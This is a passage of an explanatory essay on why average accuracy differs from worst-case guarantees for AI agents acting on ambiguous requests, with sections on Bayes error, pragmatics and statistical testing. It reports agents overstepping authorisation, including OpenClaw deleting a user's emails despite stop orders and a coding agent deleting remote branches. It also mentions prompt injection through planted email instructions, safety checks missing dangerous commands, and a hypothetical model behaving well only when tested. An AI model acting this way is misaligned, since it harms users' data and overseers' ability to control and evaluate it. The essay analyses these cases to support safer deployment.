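# Average-case accuracy and worst-case guarantees for AI that acts on inferred intent

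## What do average accuracy and a worst-case guarantee each promise?

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools that let it read mail, edit files, send messages or spend money on someone's behalf. People direct agents in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. A person who types "clean up my inbox" may want the agent to archive old mail, delete promotions or unsubscribe from newsletters, and has probably not decided which messages count as clutter, so the agent has to guess. Developers usually report the percentage of such guesses that are right over many requests, which is an average-case claim. Someone about to hand over a mailbox with ten years of contracts in it may want a worst-case guarantee that the agent will not wreck that mailbox, and a good average can be poor evidence for that.

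Longer instructions help only so far. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, borrows a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another answers that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. Nobody can rule out every answer like this in advance, so people rely on a reasonable listener to fill in the rest.

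### Where the guessing happens

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents the loop that runs its coding agent, and most agents work similarly. The model receives the request, descriptions of its tools, and the conversation so far. It replies with text, a tool call, or both. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then replies again. The loop stops when the model replies without calling a tool. Asking which files are in a folder takes two or three passes, while a large job can take dozens of tool calls.

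For the inbox, the agent might list the messages, open a few of the older ones, then archive everything from before January. That last step is a delegated action, a step taken on the user's behalf that changes something. The agent has to guess which action "clean up" refers to, which messages it covers, and whether the user would like to see a list before anything moves. Each result then requires new guesses. On the fourth pass, for example, the agent might find a folder named "Old, keep?", which the request doesn't cover.

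The loop can also lose a user's instructions. A model can take in only so much text, so when a session nears the limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may drop specific instructions from early in the session. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, thinks this happened to her in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. She had told OpenClaw, an AI agent, to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing without approval. This had worked for weeks on a small trial inbox. On her real inbox, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages and carried on while she sent it orders to stop. She said the real inbox was big enough to trigger the summarising, which lost her original instruction. This is one user's diagnosis of one session, but it fits how the loop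 works.

### Requests, intents and losses

The request, x, is the user's words plus whatever context the agent can see at that moment. In Yue's case, x seems to have lost the ban on acting partway through. The intent, t, is what the user wants done, including limits the user never mentioned. The agent sees x but never t. It picks an action a, and the loss L(a, t) is how bad that action is for a user with that intent. A misreading occurs when the agent acts on an interpretation the user did not intend. A request is underspecified when it leaves open the action, its target or its limits. For example, "clean up my inbox" leaves open all three.

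The same x can go with several t, because two users with identical mailboxes may type the same four words and want different things. No agent can distinguish between them using only the words and the mailbox. The same x can also lead to several a. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each of their tasks five times and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another run.

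Much depends on what L counts. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example in which a user asks for suggestions about an inbox, and the agent archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. The deleted emails were promotions, so the loss is zero if L counts damage, but not if it counts actions the user never authorised. Zhang and colleagues argue for counting unauthorised actions because they erode the user's control whatever the outcome. In their benchmark of 286 simulated tasks, three of the four models finished about 95% of tasks, yet 19.1% of all completed runs contained an action outside what the user had allowed. Completion rates and overstepping rates were uncorrelated across 24 combinations of model, settings and surrounding software. At least on these tasks, a deployer can infer almost nothing about how often an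 agent oversteps from how often it finishes the job.

### Average case and worst case

Set L to 1 for any misreading and to 0 otherwise. Let D be a distribution over pairs (x, t), that is, which requests come in and what people mean by them, in what proportions. Then

average-case accuracy = 1 − E[L(a, t)], with (x, t) drawn from D.

Average accuracy is the share of requests that the agent reads correctly. If the loss is measured in dollars instead of as zero or one, the expectation E[L(a, t)] is the average cost of a request.

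Neither number means much until someone states D. Sorting is a familiar example in computer science. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, describes a common version of QuickSort whose expected running time grows as n log n on a randomly ordered list of n items, but as n² on a list already in order. The n log n average is correct, but it is no use to someone whose lists are already sorted.

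Zhang and colleagues generalise too far from their own average. They built their tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had already overstepped, so their D consists of known trouble spots, as they more or less acknowledge in an appendix. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of their 6,864 runs, and they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised. The rate for ordinary inbox requests could be far lower. Yue's weeks of good results on a trial inbox were misleading in the opposite direction, because that D included no large mailboxes.

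The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that developers typically train models for average-case performance, which can fail to control the probability of rare but very harmful events.

A worst-case guarantee has no D in it. It names a set S and covers every member:

L(a, t) ≤ ℓ for every (x, t) in S, and for every action the agent might take on x.

With the zero-or-one loss and ℓ = 0, a worst-case guarantee means that the agent never misreads anything in S. The idea comes from the theory of algorithms. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, explains that analysts there sum up an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size. This is useful because users need not know which inputs matter to them. MergeSort, for example, takes time proportional to n log n on a list in any order. The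 drawback is an implicit assumption that an adversary picks the input after studying the algorithm, which Roughgarden finds rather paranoid outside security. An inbox doesn't fit neatly outside security, since strangers write much of what is in it.

A guarantee also covers only the cases in its set. One limited to mailboxes of under a thousand messages might have held without protecting Yue. Some guarantees can be met without doing anything useful, since an agent that never acts will never delete the wrong message. The Genie essay makes the same objection to scoring misreadings in isolation, because a model could get a perfect score by stalling, refusing or asking the user too many questions.

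### Two weaker claims in between

A high-probability bound keeps D but allows for luck in testing. Let R be the true rate of misreading over D. A tester draws a sample of requests from D, counts the failures and computes a ceiling r such that

Pr(R ≤ r) ≥ 1 − δ.

*SAFER* (2025), a method for sampling and filtering language models' answers, computes its ceiling with the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact formula for counts of successes and failures. With δ = 0.05, a tester who repeated the whole exercise many times, drawing a new test sample each time, would set the ceiling too low at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that the next request has a 95% chance of going well.

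An agent that misses its target can decline some requests and act only on the rest, though the price has a floor. Suppose it misreads a share μ of requests and the target is α. In the best case, every request it declines is one it would have misread. Declining a share q then leaves an error rate of (μ − q)/(1 − q) on the others, and getting this down to α takes

q ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

To cut its error rate from 20% to 1%, the agent must decline at least 19% of requests, even if it knows exactly which ones it would get wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) applies this minimum to statistical certificates that assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. When the original error rate μ is far above the target α, the agent must abstain often to qualify for a certificate, and the paper's experiments produced no certificates in such settings.

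A cap on loss leaves the misreadings alone and limits what they cost:

L(a, t) ≤ B for every action the agent is able to run, whatever the user meant.

A cap B on the loss from any one request is also a worst-case guarantee, but it is much easier to arrange because nobody has to get the intent right. If the inbox agent can't delete anything permanently and its trash folder keeps everything for 30 days, a wrong deletion irritates the user and perhaps takes an afternoon to fix, provided the user notices in time. The cap limits the action's blast radius, meaning how far its effects reach and how hard they are to undo. It also makes averages more useful. If the agent misreads a share ε of requests and causes no loss on the others, the expected loss per request is at most εB, and when B is small, a few bad guesses don't matter much.

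A hypothetical agent receives 1,000 test requests drawn from D and reads 990 correctly. Nine times it archives newsletters when the user wanted to unsubscribe, which wastes about $2 of the user's time. Once it permanently deletes a folder of tax records, at a cost of $5,000.

| Claim | What the deployer requires | What the test gives | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case accuracy | At least 98% correct readings | 99% | Yes |
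| High-probability bound | Misreading rate below 1.5%, with 95% confidence | A ceiling of about 1.7% | No |
| Cap on loss | No action costs more than $100 | One cost $5,000 | No |
| Worst-case guarantee | No misreading of any inbox request | Ten misreadings | No |

The average loss is $5.02 per request, and $5.00 of that comes from the single deletion. A second agent that misreads 50 of the 1,000 requests, losing $2 each time, is only 95% accurate and misses the deployer's first requirement. But it costs its users an average of ten cents per request, and most people would rather trust it with their mailbox.

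Averaging the harm from errors instead of counting them reveals the problem here, but only because the deletion happened to occur in the test. Even a correct average can hide how severe an agent's worst errors are, which is what a user most wants to know. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with a severity of 0.25 for low and 1 for high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure rare disasters, but their safety score is itself an average.

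### Four causes of a harmful action

The reason an agent does damage affects which of these claims can cover it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which describes a safeguard for the company's coding agent, distinguishes four causes.

An agent may have the right goal but go beyond what the user authorised. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local copies. An agent may also misjudge an action's effects, for example by mistaking a shared mailbox for a private one and archiving a colleague's unanswered mail. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email containing an instruction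 to forward all invoices to an outside address. Lastly, the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice.

Overreach seems to be the everyday problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies user-reported failures, includes 498 reports (7.5%) of agents acting outside the scope of the task and 276 (4.2%) of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking. Only 81 (1.2%) concern agents that asked when they should have proceeded. These proportions are rough, because people probably complain more readily about lost mail than about a needless question. Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using 87 matched pairs of tasks. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under planted instructions.

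Overreach and misjudged effects arise from ordinary requests, so a large enough sample from D will contain them in about the right proportion. This may not be true of planted instructions, because an attacker chooses part of x, and a misreading rate measured on last month's mail may not hold for the next message. An action check is a person or program that allows or blocks each action before it runs. It can in principle stop a harmful action from any of these causes, but Anthropic's action check let through 17% of real overreaching actions in an early test. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the check let through 11% of dangerous commands in a later test.

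The concern here is overreach, misjudged effects and planted instructions. A model with its own goal is a separate problem, because it could understand "clean up my inbox" exactly as the user meant it and still do something else. It might also behave well whenever it detected a test, in which case no number of test requests would reveal its failure rate in use.

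## Could any interpreter of requests be right every time?

No interpreter can be right every time if two people can send the same request and want different things. Suppose two people have nearly full mailboxes that look the same to the agent, and both type "clean up my inbox". One wants all mail older than five years permanently deleted to free up space, while the other wants it kept but out of sight. The agent can either delete mail permanently or archive it, and archiving frees no space, so neither action suits both people. Suppose also that 97% of people who send this request from such a mailbox want deletion and 3% want archiving.

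### The minimum error

The agent sees the same thing in both cases, so whatever rule it follows, it deletes with the same probability p for both users and archives with probability 1 − p. It therefore fails a user who wanted deletion with probability 1 − p, and a user who wanted archiving with probability p. The average error is

0.97(1 − p) + 0.03p = 0.97 − 0.94p.

The error rate is smallest at p = 1, where it equals 3%. Doing nothing would fail every user. A more capable model might estimate the 97% more accurately, but it can't get the error rate below 3%, because the users disagree with each other.

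To reach the minimum, the agent has to delete every time, which fails every user who wanted the mail kept. If one of them sends the same request each month, the agent gets it wrong each month. Coding agents already behave this way. According to *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well they ask for clarification, their most common failure in single-turn tests is to silently choose a likely reading. For example, they assume that "clean up" always means dropna, a command that deletes table rows with missing values, so a user who wanted those values filled in loses the rows.

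Someone who cares most about the worst-served user would instead have the agent toss a coin. That user's chance of being misread is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is smallest when p is one half.

| Policy | Error for the 97% | Error for the 3% | Average error | Worst error for any user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always delete | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| Delete 97% of the time | 3% | 97% | 5.8% | 97% |
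| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always archive | 100% | 0% | 97% | 100% |

Even the coin toss doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee, because that would have to cover every action the agent might take. It only spreads the risk evenly, and few people would want an agent that misreads half of its requests for the sake of fairness.

The average-case and worst-case objectives often conflict less once mistakes are measured in dollars. Suppose 97% of requests mean "delete" and 3% mean "archive", and that wrongly archiving costs a user $2 of time while wrongly deleting costs $5,000. Always deleting then costs an average of $150 per request. Always archiving costs an average of $1.94 and never more than $2, so it is better on both the average and the worst case, even though it misreads most requests. In this example, archiving has the lower average cost whenever a wrong deletion costs more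 than about 32 times as much as a wrong archive.

The argument holds even though real mailboxes are never identical, because it only requires that the visible differences not reveal what the user wants. One person with one mailbox may also want different things on different days. Web searches show how common it is for the same request to come with different intents. In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009) asked people to rate search results by their own needs and, for some queries, to write down what they were looking for. For "cancer", the answers ranged from treatments for the disease to the sign of the zodiac.

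Over a whole distribution of requests, the lowest possible average error is

1 − E[maxₜ Pr(t | x)].

The Bayes error is one minus the average, across requests, of the share of users who want the most popular thing for each request. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) defines it as the best achievable error rate for a given data distribution. The formula doesn't depend on any particular model, and *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses this fact to estimate the Bayes error directly from data.

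The minimum error rate may be tiny. If one request in ten has two readings, split 97 to 3, and the rest have only one, the minimum is 0.3%. Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008), in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, found that for some search queries everyone wants the same thing, while for others people want very different results. Estimates of the minimum can also be far too high, so developers shouldn't be quick to blame their agents' errors on it. The 2025 paper on estimation shows that one method produced a "minimum" above the error rate an actual image classifier achieved.

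### Inferring meaning from a choice of words

People often work out what a speaker means from what the speaker could have said and didn't. The standard formal account of this is the rational speech act model, which comes from Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. A listener looks at a set of objects C, hears a word w, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which object r the speaker has in mind:

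Pr(r | w, C) = Pr(w | r, C) Pr(r) / Σ Pr(w | r′, C) Pr(r′), summing over every object r′ in C.

Here Pr(r) is how likely the speaker was to refer to that object in the first place, and Pr(w | r, C) is how likely someone who means r is to choose the word w. The model's speakers prefer words that narrow things down. If |w| is the number of objects that w applies to,

Pr(w | r, C) = (1/|w|) / Σ (1/|w′|), summing over the words w′ that apply to r.

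Take a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may name one colour or one shape. The speaker says "blue". Someone who means the blue square can say "blue" or "square", each of which applies to two objects, and so says "blue" half the time. Someone who means the blue circle can say "blue" or the more specific "circle", and so says "blue" with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3. If the two blue objects were equally likely to start with, the probability of the square is

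(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%.

The listener has learned something, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". But the circle still has a probability of 40%, so a listener who always picks the square will be wrong 40% of the time, even if the model describes speakers perfectly. The model outputs a probability for each meaning, but an agent that must act on one of them can't get its error rate below 40% in this case.

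Human listeners also seem to have graded expectations. Frank and Goodman had online participants divide bets among the objects. One group bet after hearing an unknown word, which measured Pr(r), and another bet after hearing a real word. The model's predictions correlated with the second group's average bets at 0.99, and at 0.87 without the easy cases where the model predicted 0 or 100.

The 60% also assumes a certain consistency in how the speaker chooses the most helpful word. Goodman and Frank's later review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), represents this consistency with a parameter α. In the example, this means replacing 1/|w| with (1/|w|)^α. The calculation above used α = 1. With α = 4, the square's probability rises to 89%, and it approaches certainty only as the speaker becomes perfectly consistent. With α = 0, for a speaker who picks any true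 word at random, it is 50%. With α = −1, for a speaker who prefers unhelpful words, the circle becomes the better guess at 57%. Goodman and Frank acknowledge a large body of evidence that real speakers are egocentric and error-prone, so a listener can't simply assume a high α.

### Why more observation doesn't settle it

An agent might hope to learn how a user errs by watching that user for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't reveal this. They give the observer every advantage by letting it know exactly what a person would do in every situation. They treat this behaviour, π, as the product of a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, mistakes included:

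p(R) = π.

The observer has to recover R from π, but every possible R fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π anyway. That planner is silly, but flipping the signs gives a more troubling alternative. If a person who wants R and plans sensibly would produce π, so would a person who wants the exact opposite and gets everything backwards.

Their example is a poker game in which Bob bets very confidently and Alice calls with a strong hand that only four tens can beat. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. Either explains the call, though the two aims are opposites.

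An observer in this position can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious plan either. Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best possible plan for what the person really wants. For any plan, the regret if the person wants R plus the regret if the person wants −R equals the gap between the best and worst plans for R. So at least one of the two regrets must be at least half that gap. The same arithmetic applies to the coin toss, where the two users' chances of being misread always add up to one.

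Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the backwards version, which Armstrong and Mindermann prove is about as simple as the sensible one. They also conjecture, with qualitative support, that silly explanations are simpler than sensible ones. That conjecture could be wrong, and the sensible explanation could be the simplest, but it would be only slightly simpler than the backwards version.

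The problem is still open in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that studies how to infer what people want from their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that, without further restrictions, behaviour doesn't determine a unique set of rewards and beliefs. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about how people err, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that even a realistic model of human behaviour will always include some wrong assumptions.

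### How far shared assumptions reach

In everyday life, the problem is less hopeless than this suggests. Most people watching Alice would say that she wants the money, and most would be right. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and which mistakes they make. An agent that shares them can rule out most of the absurd readings. Language models presumably pick up many of these assumptions from the enormous amounts of human writing they learn from.

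In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked participants questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" People gave the same answer 88% of the time when they saw a question again, so they weren't guessing. But the researchers estimated that at least ten to thirty measurably different concepts lie behind each common noun. The chance that two random people shared a concept was between 14% and 70%, depending on the animal.

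The problem for an agent is smaller than these numbers suggest. Two people with different concepts of a finch would still want it to fetch the same photographs. In a second experiment, nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Requests that depend on plain facts are probably safe for the same reason, but deciding what counts as "clutter" is much more like deciding what counts as "graceful".

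The finding that matters most for agents is that participants guessed about two thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many really did. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think they were in the majority. The 3% who want their old mail kept may therefore not realize that their request is unusual, and so have no reason to add the few words that would distinguish it.

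Agents also miss things that people do take for granted. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to set up a restricted account on a computer and switched on password login for the whole system. The minimum error doesn't account for this mistake, since hardly any administrator would have wanted that change.

### When the user hasn't decided

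Users often have no definite intent t for the agent to infer, although we have assumed one so far. In the earlier inbox example, the agent found a folder named "Old, keep?". The question mark suggests that the user never decided whether to keep its contents. If so, no agent could work out the user's decision, however skilled it was at reading people.

This differs from a limit that the user has but doesn't state, such as never deleting anything from a lawyer. As Jones and colleagues point out, no instruction can feasibly list every such limit. Nobody thinks them all through privately either, and some form only when the user sees what the agent has done and objects.

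Accuracy scores work badly in such cases. A strict tester would count both deleting and keeping the folder as misreadings, since the user intended neither, while a more lenient tester would accept both. If the tester instead chooses one correct answer in advance, the score measures agreement with the tester.

Asking the user helps, but the question may partly create the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which people reported different values depending on the order of the questions. A user who sees "Delete these 4,000 old messages?" may well decide differently from one who sees "Keep these 4,000 old messages?", and neither had an answer before seeing the question.

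### Two ways out

The mailbox example has a minimum error because no available action suits both users and the agent sees the same thing in both cases. If either condition did not hold, there would be no minimum error.

An agent with a third tool that saves old mail to the user's own computer before deleting it could satisfy both users by freeing up the space and keeping the messages. Sometimes one action can suit both users without any new tools. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, give the example of asking which building is the tallest in the world, where the answer may be the same whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. They warn that the difference can still matter later in the conversation.

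The more readings a request has, the harder it is to find an action that suits them all. In the search study, Teevan and colleagues computed the best single ranking of results for two people who had both looked up "slr digital camera". It scored 0.97 for one and 0.96 for the other, where a ranking made for that person alone would score 1. The scores fell as more people shared one ranking. Search is an easy case because a list can include results for several intentions. Even saving a copy of the old mail would upset a user who wanted it gone for privacy.

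The alternative is to get more information, which changes x and can separate users who looked the same before. The information might come from a question, a standing preference or the user's past choices. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested agents on the same tasks with and without clarified instructions. With clarification, more tasks went from unreliable to reliable than the reverse for every model. Whether to ask a question depends on how disruptive it would be and how serious a wrong guess would be.

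Before it can ask for clarification, an agent has to notice that a request is ambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, so a model that knows only one of the films won't know to ask which the user means. In the paper's tests, larger models found more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of finding them all. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that even when models can recognise an ambiguous question, as they often do when told to analyse it, they rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it.

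Users can't always supply the missing information. Three participants in the 2009 search study looked up "Microsoft" and described their aims in almost the same words, roughly "information about the company". Of the 40 results, 26 were rated relevant by at least one of them, but only six of those 26 got the same rating from two or more participants.

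## What does a small error rate mean over millions of actions, and can testing confirm it?

At an error rate of 0.1%, an agent misreads about 10,000 requests in ten million actions, if each action answers one request. A popular agent can take that many actions within days. Meta launched Muse, an agent that can send email, book travel and shop, in September 2026. More than 10 million people had started using it by late October, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, and Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that around 25% of users engage with it daily. If Muse takes just one action a day for each of those 2.5 million people, it reaches ten million actions in four days.

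Many misreadings would do little harm. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything, which gives the user a chance to catch a mistake. But if one in a hundred of the 10,000 misreadings permanently deletes files worth $5,000, the deletions cost $500,000 in total. The deployer needs to know the rate of these costly misreadings, which here is one in 100,000 actions. Rates that small are much harder to measure.

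### Expected counts and the chance of at least one

Write n for the number of actions and ε for the misreading rate. The expected number of misreadings is nε. If every action has the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one misreading is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

At ε = 0.1%, this comes to 9.5% after 100 actions, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000.

The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They approximate the chance of at least one harmful output by nε, the number of queries times the chance per query, which is 1. That approximation only works when nε is small. The model does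 average one harmful output a day, but about 37% of days have none and about a quarter have two or more, so the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

A deployer who wants a 95% chance of no misreadings in ten million actions needs an error rate of about one in 200 million.

### One model makes the same mistakes for everyone

The formula for the probability of at least one misreading assumes that each action has the same independent chance of a misreading. That assumption doesn't hold for an agent that serves everybody with the same model, because every copy has the same blind spots, whereas those of ten thousand human assistants would differ from person to person.

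Suppose an agent reads every request correctly except "clear out my old threads", which makes up 0.1% of requests and which it always misreads as an order to delete. Over ten million requests, it makes about 10,000 errors, the same as an agent that errs at random on one request in a thousand. But the two agents can affect very different numbers of users. If each user sends 1,000 requests, random errors affect 63% of users at least once. If one user in a thousand sends only the misread phrase and nobody else sends it, 99.9% of users never see an error, while the agent misreads every request from the remaining 0.1%.

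Real models fall somewhere in between. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, five times each in one run and 150 times each in another. The share of unsafe responses was nearly the same, 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second. If every prompt had the same 7.5% chance of failing, about 1,840 prompts would have failed at least once in five tries, and practically all of them in 150. Instead, 771 failed at least once in five tries and 1,554 in 150. Nearly three quarters of the prompts never failed in 150 tries, so the failures were concentrated on the others. They may be even more concentrated than these counts suggest, because the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of sampled responses, and a single false alarm in 150 tries is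 enough to count a prompt as failing.

These were unsafe answers rather than misreadings, but the same arithmetic applies. Small changes in wording can also greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions. They estimate that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries, but 19% of the time for the worst of its 25 rewordings.

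Clustering also lets a developer who finds one bad phrasing remove thousands of errors with one fix. Bad phrasings tend to resemble each other, which helps in predicting them. Broadwater and Broadwater took the prompts that had passed all of their first five tries and used their wording and meaning to rank them by predicted risk. The riskiest tenth by this ranking contained 25% of the prompts that later failed.

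Some tests are much less informative than they look. A tester who runs 30 requests 100 times each has 3,000 results but has sampled only 30 requests from D, the distribution of what users ask and mean.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a tester draws n requests independently from D and the agent reads all of them correctly. An agent with a true misreading rate of ε does this with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that probability to 5%:

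(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its misreading rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up.

| Misreading rate | Expected misreadings in ten million actions | Chance of at least one | Clean tests needed to show a rate this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Practically 100% | 3,000 |
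| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.995% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 30 million |
| 1 in 200 million | 0.05 | 5% | 600 million |

An agent can pass 3,000 tests without a mistake and still make 10,000 misreadings in ten million actions. It might also make none, since 3/n is an upper bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it.

An agent that barely meets the required error rate will usually fail such a test. If its true rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it needs a true rate of about one in 58 million. The tester can decide in advance to allow one failure, but this raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n for n tests, so the same claim requires 4.7 million tests.

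A large developer could probably afford to run three million tests. Judging whether the agent passed each one is harder, because someone has to know what the user meant. At one minute per test, the judging would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time worker. A program can do it instead, but it will also make mistakes. If it overlooks half of all misreadings at random, the ceiling doubles to 6/n. If it misreads "clear out my old threads" the same way the agent does, it will approve every deletion, and no number of tests will reveal the problem.

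### What safety engineers concluded about testing

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software, whose reliability targets are far stricter than one in a million. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a program runs for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

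These figures assume that the tester runs the program at its normal speed. Butler and Finelli note that a slow system can be much easier to test. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Personal agents are closer to this case than flight software is, because a user may send only a few requests a day while a developer can run thousands of tests at once. The result for flight software therefore doesn't carry over directly. But Butler and Finelli add that the tester must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. For agents, this checking is hard to speed up.

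Combining several mediocre systems would avoid all this testing only if they rarely failed on the same requests. If three agents each misread 0.1% of requests, the majority decides, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together on about three requests in a million, or 30 in ten million. If they all misread the same requests, the majority will be wrong on 10,000 in ten million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams wrote 27 versions of one program. Over a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

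Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why versions fail on the same inputs even when the teams that wrote them never talk. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one version fails on is probably hard, and the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. An ambiguous request is hard in this sense. Three agents that all guess the most common meaning will all fail the user who meant something else. A deployer therefore can't assume that the errors are independent, and measuring how often the agents fail together takes as many tests as measuring any other rate that small.

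Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, they show that after a failure-free period t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. If we count requests instead of hours, an agent that has passed 3,000 tests without a failure has an even chance of handling the next 3,000 requests correctly, but only a 0.03% chance of handling the next ten million correctly. After three million tests without a failure, its chance of handling the next ten million correctly is 23%.

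Someone with good reasons to trust the agent beforehand would be more optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini look at where such reasons could come from, including the developer's record. If eight earlier products all met their targets and an observer knows nothing else, the chance that the ninth will meet its target is 9/10. That is encouraging but far from near-certainty, and it assumes that the ninth product resembles the others and that somebody established that the first eight met their targets.

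Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the frequent faults show up early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from one command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total amount of testing grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Ten million copies running around the clock would hit one such fault 2,000 times a year.

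A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity. To be sure that the fix hasn't done so, a tester has to run the corrected program for a long time without failures. The same goes for retraining an agent after a bad test. Rerunning the old tests shows that the agent now handles those requests, but establishing a new 3/n ceiling on its failure rate takes n new requests without a failure.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe colleagues who reject such calculations because they consider estimating failure probabilities for design faults infeasible and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini answer that anyone who prefers one way of approving systems to another must believe it leads to fewer accidents, which is already a claim about probabilities. This seems right for agents too, since a company that releases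 an agent accepts some failure rate even if it doesn't state one.

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say the basic message of 1993 still stands, although faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt now is whether people can trust the testing setup and whatever decides which outputs are correct. Littlewood and Strigini also deny ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, recommends statistical testing while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

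### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

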